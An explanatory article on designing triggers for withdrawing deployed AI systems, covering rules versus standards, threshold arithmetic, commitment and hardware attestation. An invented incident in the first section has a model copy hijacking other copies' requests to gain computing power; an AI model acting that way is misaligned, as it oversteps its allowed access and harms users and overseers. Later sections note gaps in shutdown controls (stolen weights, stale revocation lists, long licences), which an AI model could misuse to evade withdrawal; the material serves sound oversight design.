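# Bright-line and judgment-based triggers for withdrawing a deployed AI system

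## What a withdrawal trigger is and how the two kinds differ

Withdrawing a deployed AI system means taking it out of use, either for everyone or only for some users, functions or places. Companies withdraw their own products, and a government may order a withdrawal, as the United States did in June 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. A trigger is whatever starts the withdrawal, either a condition that somebody wrote down beforehand or a decision that somebody with authority makes at the time.

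A bright-line trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that a machine or a clerk can check without using judgment. For example, a company might stop its chatbot whenever users complain about more than 3% of its answers in an hour, a rate that software can calculate. A judgment-based trigger requires an authorized person or body to weigh evidence and decide. The company's rule might instead be that the head of security will stop the chatbot when it "seriously endangers users". Someone would then have to read the complaints and judge how serious they are, and two careful people could disagree.

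In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed stopping conditions for AI systems, which he called "tripwires". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes them as tests run on a system without its knowledge, with a shutdown if it crosses a boundary of behavior, ability or content. John Danaher noted in a 2014 commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Bostrom recognized that developers might grow impatient with tripwires that kept halting their work. Later writers, including the Carnegie Endowment (2024), use "tripwire" for the levels of dangerous ability at which a company has promised to have safeguards in place.

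### The five parts of a trigger

Both kinds of trigger have five parts: a signal, a test applied to the signal, a person or mechanism that decides, an action, and a restoration condition. The restoration condition is what the operator must show before the system may return.

Plant engineers divide automatic shutdown equipment in a similar way. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) explains that under IEC 61511, an international standard for industrial safety systems, the equipment consists of sensors (such as a pressure gauge), logic solvers (a small computer) and final elements (a valve). An AI company also has to decide who may overrule the trigger and who may redeploy the system, which this list of hardware doesn't cover.

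US nuclear regulation covers all five parts. Under *Technical specifications*, a section of the eCFR (the government's online edition of its rules), every reactor has "safety limits" on important process variables. Instrument readings are the signal, and the limit is the test. If a reading exceeds the limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, even if someone argues that this particular excess was harmless. The operator then notifies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviews the cause and records what it did to prevent a repeat. The reactor may not restart until the Commission authorizes it. The trigger therefore combines a bright line for shutdown with a regulator's judgment about restart.

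*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response guide for AI developers, describes an invented case that involves both kinds of decision. Customers reach a language model through an API, the interface by which their software sends requests to the provider's machines. Between 1 and 2 a.m. the model starts returning answers unrelated to the questions. The company learns only later that one copy of the model was hijacking requests meant for other copies to get more computing power. Users can mark answers as unsatisfactory, and when the share of "unsatisfactory" marks reaches 3%, software closes the API to everyone except a short list of essential customers.

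People then take over. The security team studies the traffic that is still running, confirms with a few customers that they never sent the requests, and concludes by 5 a.m. that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, so the team lead consults the company's playbook and shuts the model down completely without waiting for them. Once the team has traced the hack to the model itself, the company keeps the model off. It also won't bring back earlier versions until it knows whether they have the same tendency.

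A limit that sounds strict can be quite lax when it is set on a stand-in for what people care about. In this scenario, about 15% of answers go wrong in the first hour and about 30% by the end of the second, but users see only about a tenth of the bad answers because the rest go straight into automated processes. If the 3% complaint limit is a share of all answers, it trips only when the true failure rate reaches 30%, even if users complain about every bad answer they see.

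A company can also choose who decides to withdraw a system. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. An AI company could likewise let several people each halt a service without the others' agreement. It could instead reserve that power for one executive, but it would then need a plan for when that executive can't be reached.

### Rules, standards and the ground between them

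Lawyers have argued for decades over this choice, which they call "rules" versus "standards". *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses the speed limit as an example. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because the driver's speed alone determines whether they broke it. A law against driving "faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because a court has to consider the road, the weather and anything else that affects what speed is reasonable.

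Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they are given their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a court gives a standard much of its content afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards more work to interpret and apply. Kaplow treats this distinction as separate from how simple or complex a law is, and the same holds for AI triggers. A bright-line trigger could have forty pages of conditions, provided a clerk could work through them, while a trigger as short as "Stop if it is dangerous" calls for judgment in every case.

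In practice the two kinds overlap. Korobkin places rules and standards at opposite ends of a spectrum and describes how each can move toward the other. If judges excuse speeding drivers often and unpredictably, the 65-mile limit becomes something like a standard. Conversely, a vague duty to provide "habitable" housing becomes partly a rule once courts treat any unheated apartment as uninhabitable because an earlier court found one so. Similarly, if a company's duty manager may waive the 3% limit "for good reason" and does so every other week, the trigger is judgment-based even though it includes a number. A safety board that no longer discusses leaks of medical records and always closes the service after one is applying an unwritten bright-line trigger.

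Some thresholds look fixed but require judgment to apply. One sample threshold from O'Brien and colleagues is "demonstrable evidence" that someone has used a model to design a novel, dangerous pathogen. A biologist would have to judge whether the pathogen was novel and how dangerous it was, and someone else might dispute the evidence. Crossing the threshold then leads to an emergency meeting, which involves a second judgment.

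### What is observed and how it is decided

Withdrawal triggers differ in two ways that people often conflate. A trigger may respond to a broken constraint or to an actual harm, and either a mechanical check or a person's judgment may determine whether it has been met. All four combinations exist, though it is natural to associate mechanical checks with constraints and human judgment with harms.

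| | A mechanical check decides | A person or body weighs and decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Broken constraint** | A server cannot prove that it runs approved software, so it loses access to the model | Reviewers ask whether a script the model wrote was forbidden hacking material |
| **Actual harm** | Any death in a collision stops a robotaxi fleet | Executives find a chatbot's abusive posts bad enough to take it down |

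The server in the table fails an attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware or software that a system is running in an approved state. A signature is either valid or invalid, and many access constraints (the rules on who or what may reach a model, its weights or its tools) are also yes-or-no checks.

Other constraints require judgment. Suppose a provider forbids its model to hand out material for gaining unauthorized access to computers. The prohibition is firm, but the same network-scanning script can serve an administrator checking the office network or an intruder looking for a way in. Someone has to decide whether the script counts as prohibited material, and will want to know who asked for it and why. The reactor regulations contain a real case of judgment about a broken constraint. If an operator finds that the automatic safety system does not function as required, it must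 take "appropriate action, which may include shutting down the reactor". The operator has to decide what to do even if nobody has been hurt and no safety limit has been passed.

A mechanical harm trigger is easiest to build where the harm is physical and the causal chain is short. For the robotaxi fleet, a clerk with a collision report and a death certificate can apply "any death stops the service". A chatbot is harder because someone must judge whether a conversation led to a suicide. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act requires this kind of judgment, since its definition of "serious incident" includes an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death. A strictly mechanical trigger would have to ignore cause. It might count every death in which a police report names the product, but it would then also stop the service over deaths the product did not contribute to.

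Judged harm is the most familiar of the four. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days because it produced fabricated information. Toxicity and fabrication are matters of degree, so someone had to decide how much justified withdrawal.

Keeping the two questions apart helps a designer see the benefit of each choice. A constraint trigger can fire before anyone is hurt, and a mechanical decision can be immediate, but neither benefit depends on the other. O'Brien and colleagues favor automatic action where failure is fast or cannot be undone. For example, once a pathogen design has reached a user's screen, it is too late to discuss whether to act. They also want manual triggers for dangers that no preset threshold detects and for cases that need careful deliberation.

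### Actions short of shutdown

A trigger can restrict a system without shutting it down completely. O'Brien and colleagues gave the name "deployment corrections" to a graded set of restrictions, in five categories, that a developer can place on a model already in use. They based the set largely on a list of deployment controls that Shevlane and colleagues published earlier in 2023.

The mildest corrections apply to particular users. A provider can block an abuser's account, or keep an allowlist of trusted customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. Limits on frequency come next, such as a cap on prompts per hour or on the number of applications that may run on the model. Restrictions on capabilities and features are more restrictive still. The provider can filter outputs, reduce how much text the model can take in at once, or stop customers from fine-tuning it (training it further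 for their own purposes). Limits on use cases bar the model from high-stakes work or cut off its access to outside tools. The last category is shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power to destroying the model. A developer may add a moratorium that lasts until independent reviewers approve a return.

Developers can combine these measures, and the right mix depends on the threat. In one of the invented cases, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, and users turn its model into autonomous agents that run nonstop. Some of the agents run a campaign to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts the cap several months later. In another case, attackers use a rival's leaked model to defeat a company's filters. The company considers keeping access for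 its allowlisted customers, but attackers could use the leaked model to hack their accounts, so the company removes access for everyone.

Full removal is also the action that most harms people who did nothing wrong. It can break every product built on the model, and in some industries that could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw partly because they had been out so briefly that little depended on them.

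### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

The EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" and "recall" differently from everyday English. "Withdrawal" covers any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. "Recall" covers any measure that aims to get back a system already made available to deployers (the organizations and people who use it under their own authority), take it out of service, or disable its use.

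A provider that closes its model to new European customers is therefore making a withdrawal in the Act's sense. Cutting off existing customers is a recall, even though nothing is physically returned. Most of what English speakers would call withdrawing a chatbot is a recall in EU terms, and the distinction matters when reading the legal powers to order one or the other.

### Hosted and open-weight models

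Either measure requires that somebody can still reach the system. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, so the provider can refuse a request, filter the answer or turn the machines off. Every correction described above depends on that control.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, are public. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it without sending requests to the developer. Taking down the download page doesn't remove the copies people already have. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), reports that copies spread quickly after a release and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions with every safeguard deliberately removed. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework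 because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". Restrictions on stolen weights are also largely unenforceable. If a business partner holds a copy, the developer needs a contract that requires the partner to follow its decisions.

Cloud companies could shut down some copies of an AI system that its developer no longer controls. Most large-scale AI services run on computing clusters that cloud companies own, so a cloud company could find out who is running a dangerous copy and shut that copy down, much as web hosts take down the servers of illegal marketplaces. O'Brien and colleagues warn that tracing an incident to the right cloud company would still take work, and cloud companies can't shut down a copy on someone's private machines.

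Open-weight models also limit what a provider achieves by withdrawing a hosted model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag of open-weight models behind the leading closed ones at less than a year. If a provider withdraws a model because of what it can do, people may therefore be able to download much the same ability within a year. The lag hardly matters if the reason is a fault specific to that model.

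## Weighing false alarms against missed dangers

While a provider can still switch off its model, it will rarely know for certain whether the model is dangerous. It may withdraw an acceptably safe system (a false alarm) or leave a dangerous one running (a missed danger). Lowering the limit on a trigger makes missed dangers rarer but false alarms more common, so the right limit depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

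### The withdrawal inequality

Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. W is the cost of withdrawing a safe system, including the work its users lose. H is the net harm that the provider avoids by withdrawing a dangerous one, after subtracting the cost of the withdrawal itself. Withdrawal then has an expected benefit of p × H and an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. The benefit is larger when

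p > W / (W + H)

If leaving a dangerous system deployed would do as much harm as withdrawing a safe one, the provider should withdraw only when danger is more likely than not. If it would do 99 times as much harm, a 1% chance of danger is enough.

Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic answer. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + r), where r is the benefit of treating a sick patient divided by the harm of treating a healthy one. This is the inequality above, with H as the benefit and W as the harm.

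The formula can give the wrong answer if someone counts the same uncertainty twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of this when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot. An AI company could make a similar mistake. Suppose its model has a 20% chance of having a certain flaw, and a flawed model has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident with a loss of 100W. H is then a tenth of 100W, minus W for the withdrawal itself, or 9W. The threshold is 10%, so the company should withdraw. Comparing the 2% chance of an accident with that threshold would count the one-in-ten chance twice, because H already includes it. If "dangerous" means "going to cause an accident", p is 2%, but H is 99W and the threshold is 1%, so the company should still withdraw.

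Sometimes a company knows that its model has a flaw but not whether the flaw will cause an accident. For the medical version of this case, Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a second threshold, which is the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of the risk that treatment removes. Suppose withdrawing a model does as much harm as a 2% chance of the accident. If withdrawal removes the whole risk, the company should withdraw when the risk is above 2%. If withdrawal removes only half the risk, because some of the people misusing the model would move to an open-weight one, the threshold is 4%. The threshold also depends on the decision-maker's values, so a company that gives its own losses twice the weight of harm to outsiders will wait until the risk is twice as high.

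### A good alarm for a rare danger

Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.5% of deployed systems are dangerous, and that an alarm goes off for 95% of the dangerous systems and 2% of the safe ones. Among 20,000 systems, the alarm goes off for 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 398 of the 19,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 493 alarms are genuine, so the probability that a system is dangerous after an alarm is about 19%.

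If H is nine times W, the threshold is 10% and the provider should withdraw the system. If H is three times W, the threshold is 25%, and the alarm justifies an investigation but not, by itself, a withdrawal. The break-even value of H is a little over four times W. A company whose policy is to withdraw whenever the alarm goes off has in effect decided that 19% is enough.

When the danger is rare, cutting false alarms helps more than catching the last few dangerous systems. Catching every dangerous system would raise the 19% only to 20%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1.4% would raise it to just over 25%, enough to justify withdrawal even when H is only three times W. The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on how often the check runs. An hourly check with a 2% false-alarm rate stops a safe system about once every 50 hours. Sequential tests are designed to handle this problem.

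The 0.5% share of dangerous systems is harder to estimate than the alarm's error rates, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 0.1% of systems are dangerous, a system that sets off the alarm has a 4.5% chance of being dangerous. If 2% are, the chance is 49%. A company releasing a new kind of model has no long record from which to estimate the share, so two careful people could reach very different conclusions from the same alarm.

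When the potential harm is very large, a system may be safe enough to run only while a working monitor raises no alarm. If H is 1,000 times W, the threshold is 0.1%, so a system with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous shouldn't run without further evidence that it is safe. If a working monitor raises no alarm, that probability falls to about 0.03%, and the system can run. If the monitor breaks, the probability returns to 0.5%, and the provider should stop the system. This is the argument for a fail-closed design, which stops the system when a check fails or never finishes. The argument is much weaker when H is only a few times W.

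### What delay adds

The thresholds so far apply when the provider must decide on the evidence it already has, but often it could run another test first. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that when an imperfect test is available, the single threshold splits into two. A doctor then has the three options that *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes: do nothing below the lower threshold, investigate between the two, and treat at once above the upper one.

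Suppose the AI provider has a second, independent test that flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The two thresholds are 3.6% and 75% if H is three times W, and 1.2% and 50% if H is nine times W. The 19% probability of danger falls between the thresholds in both cases, so if the second test were free and instantaneous, the provider should run it before withdrawing the system.

Real tests take time, and a dangerous system can do harm in the meantime, so the provider has to decide whether to pause the system while it investigates. Only the consequences during the investigation matter for that decision, because the provider will decide again when it ends.

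Suppose H is three times W, the test takes a day, and the loss from a day offline is a twentieth of W. If half the harm would happen on that day, a pause is worthwhile at any probability above about 3%, so the alarm that didn't justify a full withdrawal does justify a day's pause. If only a hundredth of the harm would happen on that day, the threshold for pausing rises to about 63%, and the provider should leave the system on while it runs the test.

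Medicine has cases at both extremes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it is lethal and they need to act quickly, but that they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy, which is highly toxic.

A milder restriction can also be worthwhile while the provider investigates. For example, a cap on use might do a tenth as much harm as withdrawing a safe system and prevent half the harm from a dangerous one. If leaving a dangerous system running does three times as much harm as withdrawing a safe one, the cap is worthwhile when the probability that the system is dangerous is above about 6%.

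A duty manager could do this arithmetic at the time, so it doesn't require a bright-line trigger. But if most of the harm happens within seconds, a person would decide too late, and only a condition fixed beforehand could stop the system soon enough.

### The cost of writing rules and applying standards

Rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so Kaplow concluded that the case for a rule is stronger when a law will apply more often. Suppose a precise trigger would cost a company $200,000 more to write than "stop if it seriously endangers users", but each case under the vaguer wording would cost $5,000 more to decide. The precise trigger is cheaper if the company expects more than 40 cases.

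Errors can outweigh that saving. Kaplow also discusses laws that cover too much or too little. In a withdrawal trigger, these faults produce false alarms and missed dangers. Someone writing a rule has to foresee the cases, whereas someone applying a standard can look at the one that happened.

AI catastrophes are rare and varied, so Kaplow's reasoning favors standards. Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that researchers at MIT have catalogued more than 1,000 risks from AI. Writing an exact trigger for each would take an enormous amount of work, and most would never fire.

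However, a rule can apply often even if the disaster it guards against is rare. A rule that only approved software may connect to a model applies every time a server connects, perhaps millions of times a day, and no committee could judge each connection. Kaplow's reasoning therefore supports bright lines for routine events that a machine can observe, including some that come before a catastrophe, and judgment for unusual events that nobody has described in advance.

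Speed also favors rules, because harm can continue while people deliberate over how to apply a standard. In O'Brien and colleagues' invented case of a model hijacking requests, the security team needed until 5 a.m. to work out what was happening. If the harm done in each hour of deliberation far exceeds the salaries paid for it, a company might want a precise trigger even for an event it expects only once, though it would still have to foresee the event well enough to describe it.

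### Binding a later decision-maker

So far the argument has assumed that whoever decides at the time will weigh W and H honestly. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that discretion can lead to worse results than a rule even when the decision-maker is honest. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people knew the government would never build dams there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build the houses and the government then builds the dams. Each decision is sensible when it is made, yet the result is worse than if the law had forbidden the houses.

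In their two-period model, a policymaker with discretion chooses the second-period policy π₂ that is best given what people have already done. The best overall plan takes account of a further term:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the brackets measures how much people's earlier choices, x₁, change with the policy they expect. The part in brackets measures how much those choices affect social welfare, S, both directly and through people's later choices, x₂. Discretion gives the best result only if one of the two parts is zero. Otherwise it falls short because, by the second period, the earlier choices are in the past and nothing makes the policymaker consider how expectations shaped them. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause, since their policymaker takes the whole future into account.

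Customers of an AI model could behave like the people on the flood plain. Suppose H is nine times W as long as customers keep a fallback, such as an older model. The threshold is then 10%, so the alarm with a 19% chance of being genuine justifies withdrawal. But customers may stop paying for fallbacks if they expect the provider never to switch off a model that so many products rely on. If W then triples while H stays the same, the threshold rises to 25%, and the same alarm no longer justifies withdrawal. The model stays on, as customers expected, and everyone is exposed to a danger that the provider would once have removed. A bright-line trigger that customers believed in would have given them a reason to keep their fallbacks.

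The more familiar worry is that the person in charge will be weak or short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, attributes many of the biggest policy blunders to incompetence or interest groups rather than to the problem Kydland and Prescott described. In Stokey's model, power passes at random between a far-sighted government and a short-sighted one. A simple rule can help if the short-sighted kind is likely enough, because it restrains that government a good deal and changes the far-sighted one's policy only mildly. An AI company that loses revenue while its model is off has similar grounds for restraining whoever is in charge at the time.

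Reputation can sometimes substitute for a rule. Stokey notes that if the same situation keeps recurring and people are patient enough, a policymaker with discretion may behave well to keep the public's trust. This requires that the public can see what the policymaker did. Stokey discusses a central bank that can either fix an exchange rate, which everyone can observe, or control the growth of money, which people can only infer. A bank that can't bind itself may do better with the exchange rate, even if the exchange rate is somewhat less closely tied to inflation. Likewise, a complaint rate is a crude measure of danger, but if the company publishes it, outsiders can check whether the company withdrew the model when it should have. Reputation is less useful against catastrophes, which are too rare for a company to build up a record of handling them well.

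Binding oneself in advance can also help against outside pressure. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to them. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than the house is worth to them, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An AI company is in a similar position if its duty staff have no power to waive a trigger when a large customer calls and demands that the model stay on.

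Schelling also identifies weaknesses in this tactic. The other side must know about the commitment, or the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The seller might also pay the third party to cancel the bet. Similarly, if the board can easily lift the trigger, the customer will press it to do so. If both sides have bound themselves, neither can give way. A company that has promised regulators a shutdown and promised a hospital uninterrupted service will have to break one of its promises.

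In *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, Schelling (1984) advised people making rules for themselves to "use bright lines and clear definitions" and to permit no exceptions, and preferred qualitative limits to quantitative ones where possible. "The model never controls payments" would fit that advice better than "the model controls payments of up to $500", because once $500 is allowed, someone may be tempted to ask for $600.

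However, John's *When Commitment Fails* presents evidence that people frequently choose the wrong commitment contract and are harmed by it, often because they misjudge their own self-control. A company that overestimates its resolve might adopt a strict limit and then waive it the first time it applies. By then, customers may have paid for fallbacks because they relied on the promise, and few people would believe the company's next promise.

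A binding commitment can leave room for discretion. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied people who want to be free to respond to new information but expect to be tempted to overspend. The best arrangement in their model always included a minimum level of saving. The closest equivalent for AI would be a short list of conditions under which the company must withdraw the model, while it remains free to withdraw it in other cases.

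### The case for flexible oversight

Coglianese and Crum argue against relying mainly on fixed rules for AI. They compare such rules to guardrails, which work only if somebody knows where the road runs, and argue that AI tools are too varied and change too fast for that. They give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes, so the rule would miss the danger and the harm could continue even if the developer complied.

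One proposal would require companies to keep AI on a "leash". Each company would have to look for the risks in its own systems, plan how to control them, monitor the results and update the plan, and regulators or outside auditors would check its work. Rules of this type have reduced foodborne illness and, in some US states, toxic air pollution. This evidence supports the approach, but it comes from hazards that managers can study over months, so it has little bearing on an AI system that fails within minutes.

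One of the accidents Coglianese and Crum describe shows the difficulty. In 2018 a self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was. The human there to take over was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. That might have helped prevent the emergency, but once it had begun, safety depended on the human reacting within seconds.

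Coglianese and Crum's argument leaves some room for withdrawal triggers. They expect companies to set some fixed limits of their own, and they accept targeted rules for well-understood risks, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm. A withdrawal trigger only has to specify a condition under which a model must stop, not how to build a safe one. The objection about variety still applies to any company that relies on a fixed list of such conditions, because the next danger may not be on it. But Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that flexible oversight also has a weakness, since companies may merely "go through the motions" of managing risk without continuing supervision.

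Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also favor flexibility in *From Principles to Rules*, but mostly as a starting point. They want regulators to begin with broad principles and close oversight, then write more specific rules as good practices emerge and their own expertise grows. They would keep some requirements abstract for now, such as those on misuse, which could include readiness to "rapidly de-deploy" a model. Coglianese and Crum, by contrast, think flexible regulation will always be necessary.

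Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that more rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, but they don't think this settles the choice between rules and principles, because companies that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule.

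Regulation can also move from specific requirements toward principles. US nuclear regulators began to do this in the 1990s, after their requirements had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. But they kept the bright-line rule that a reactor must shut down if it exceeds a safety limit.

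## Triggers on a broken access constraint or a failed attestation

A reactor's safety limit works as a bright line because the limited quantity can be measured with an instrument. Access constraints on a hosted model have a similar advantage because the provider can log every request and refuse any that breaks a rule. The table gives typical arrangements for four constraints.

| Constraint | What the provider logs | What counts as a breach | What software can stop |
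|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay on approved machines | Reads of the weight files, large transfers out of the network, requests for decryption keys | A read or transfer by a machine or account that isn't on the approved list | The transfer, the account and any further key requests |
| Only approved users and regions have access | Accounts, network addresses, the location of chips | A request from an unlisted account or place | The request or the whole account |
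| An agent uses only permitted tools | Each tool call and its inputs | A call to any other tool | The call or the agent's whole run |
| Revoked keys no longer work | Each use of a key | Any use after the provider has revoked it | The request made with that key |

Stopping a transfer of weights helps only if the software catches it before the file has left. A provider can limit the damage from theft by encrypting the stored weights and giving the key only to approved machines, so the stolen file is useless on its own. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judged that securing weights still takes significant effort in practice, and that nobody had built a working prototype of a model that can run only on particular hardware. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), hardware guarantees against cloning matter because they prevent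 covert copies that would escape any later decision to withdraw the model. The law can also require a developer to report weight theft.

Blocking an account is simple, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists it among the measures cloud companies can already use. Finding out who is behind the account is harder, and a customer refused by one cloud company can split the work among several others. A condition that the provider can't check at all, like the nationality condition in the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5, can't work as a bright-line trigger.

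Regional limits can apply to chips as well as users. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be congested. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends following up leads from these checks with physical inspections. CSET judged the cost feasible but not trivial, and warned that the method has significant shortcomings.

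The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether it could meet such a requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in a proposed US law "potentially infeasible". But according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, said privately that they could do the tracking.

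Tool permissions matter most for agents, which can send email, run code or spend money. *KNOX* (2026) describes a design in which software uses the user's request to work out which tools an agent may use, before the agent starts. The system signs this policy so that nobody can later swap it for a more permissive one, and it signs a record of every model call and every stop. An agent asked to summarize invoices might be allowed to read files but not to make payments. Any call to the payment tool is then a breach, whatever the agent's reason. But if the agent is allowed to make payments, a fraudulent payment doesn't breach the constraint.

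Using a revoked key is a clear breach, but a server can detect it only if its list of revoked keys is up to date. If servers fetch the list once a day, a stolen key can keep working for up to a day after the provider revokes it.

An intruder who replaces a server's software could remove these checks or falsify the log, so the provider also needs evidence of what each server is running.

### How remote attestation works

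Remote attestation provides that evidence. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The "attester" is the machine under examination, such as a server about to run a model. The "verifier" checks its evidence, and the "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to grant access. For an AI model, the relying party could be the service that holds the decryption key. An "endorser", usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a "reference value provider" supplies the measurements of approved software.

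An attestation check is mechanical, but people decide in advance what it accepts. The owners of the verifier and of the relying party each write a policy, and someone has to judge which software to approve.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how attestation works on AMD's server processors. It begins with a measurement. As a protected virtual machine starts, a separate security processor on the chip computes a "hash", or short fingerprint, of what it loads into memory. It does so one block of memory, or page, at a time:

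dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the fingerprint after page i, and H is SHA-384, a standard hash function. Because each fingerprint is computed from the one before it, changing a single byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final fingerprint.

This launch measurement usually covers the firmware and the core of the operating system, but not files read from disk afterwards, which normally include the model weights. To cover the weights, software that is already part of the measurement must measure them before using them. Birkholz and colleagues call this layered attestation, since each layer measures the next before starting it. The system in *EnclaveX* (2026) adds such a layer, an operating-system module that measures machine-learning applications at runtime.

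The verifier also sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the server must include in its report. Without it, an intruder could replay a report from before the break-in. AMD's format gives the server 64 bytes for the nonce and any other data the report must cover. A longer document, such as a list of the weights and safeguards on the server, can be included as a hash.

The security processor then signs the report, also called a quote, with a key it derives from secrets fused into the chip during manufacture. AMD certifies each of these keys, so the verifier can trace the signature back to AMD. A valid signature proves that a real AMD processor produced the report, but not that the server is running approved software. The verifier must also compare the measurement with its reference value, confirm that the nonce is the one it sent, and make sure that the firmware is recent enough,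 debugging is off and AMD hasn't revoked the certificate.

Some providers make their reference values public. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft publishes a policy for its Azure confidential inferencing service that specifies the approved versions of the model, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the software that runs the model.

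If everything matches, the key service releases the decryption key and the server can load the weights. Otherwise the service withholds the key and the weights stay encrypted. This stops the server before the model has answered anyone, and nobody has to find the server and switch it off. Withholding a key is less effective against a server that is already running the model, because the weights stay in its memory. The approved software therefore has to shut itself down if a later check fails.

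These protections are now fast enough for routine use. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on eight Nvidia chips in one machine, with and without encryption and hardware protection. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering requests and 10–13% when training, while poorly configured ones lost 30–40% when answering requests. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing firm, didn't measure how long attestation takes at startup or what happens when a model is spread over several machines.

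### Permission that expires

A provider can shut down its own servers, but some chips may belong to people who won't cooperate. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. In Petrie's design, the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs. When the power comes on, a circuit has an allowance of zero. It generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authority, and the authority returns a signed license for that nonce. The circuit checks the signature and raises its allowance. The allowance falls by one with every operation, and at zero the circuit stops working. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable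 most of the circuits without damaging the logic they control. 10,000 security circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100 chip.

A license that survives network failures also delays withdrawal. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a lost connection doesn't stop legitimate work. If a license lasts seven days and the owner renews it every day, the chip can keep running for at least six days after the authority decides to stop it. That is far too slow for a danger that does most of its harm within hours. A provider with a reliable connection to its own servers can use permissions that last only minutes. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar mechanism for ordinary computers, a "watchdog" that forces a reboot if it stops receiving fresh attestation results.

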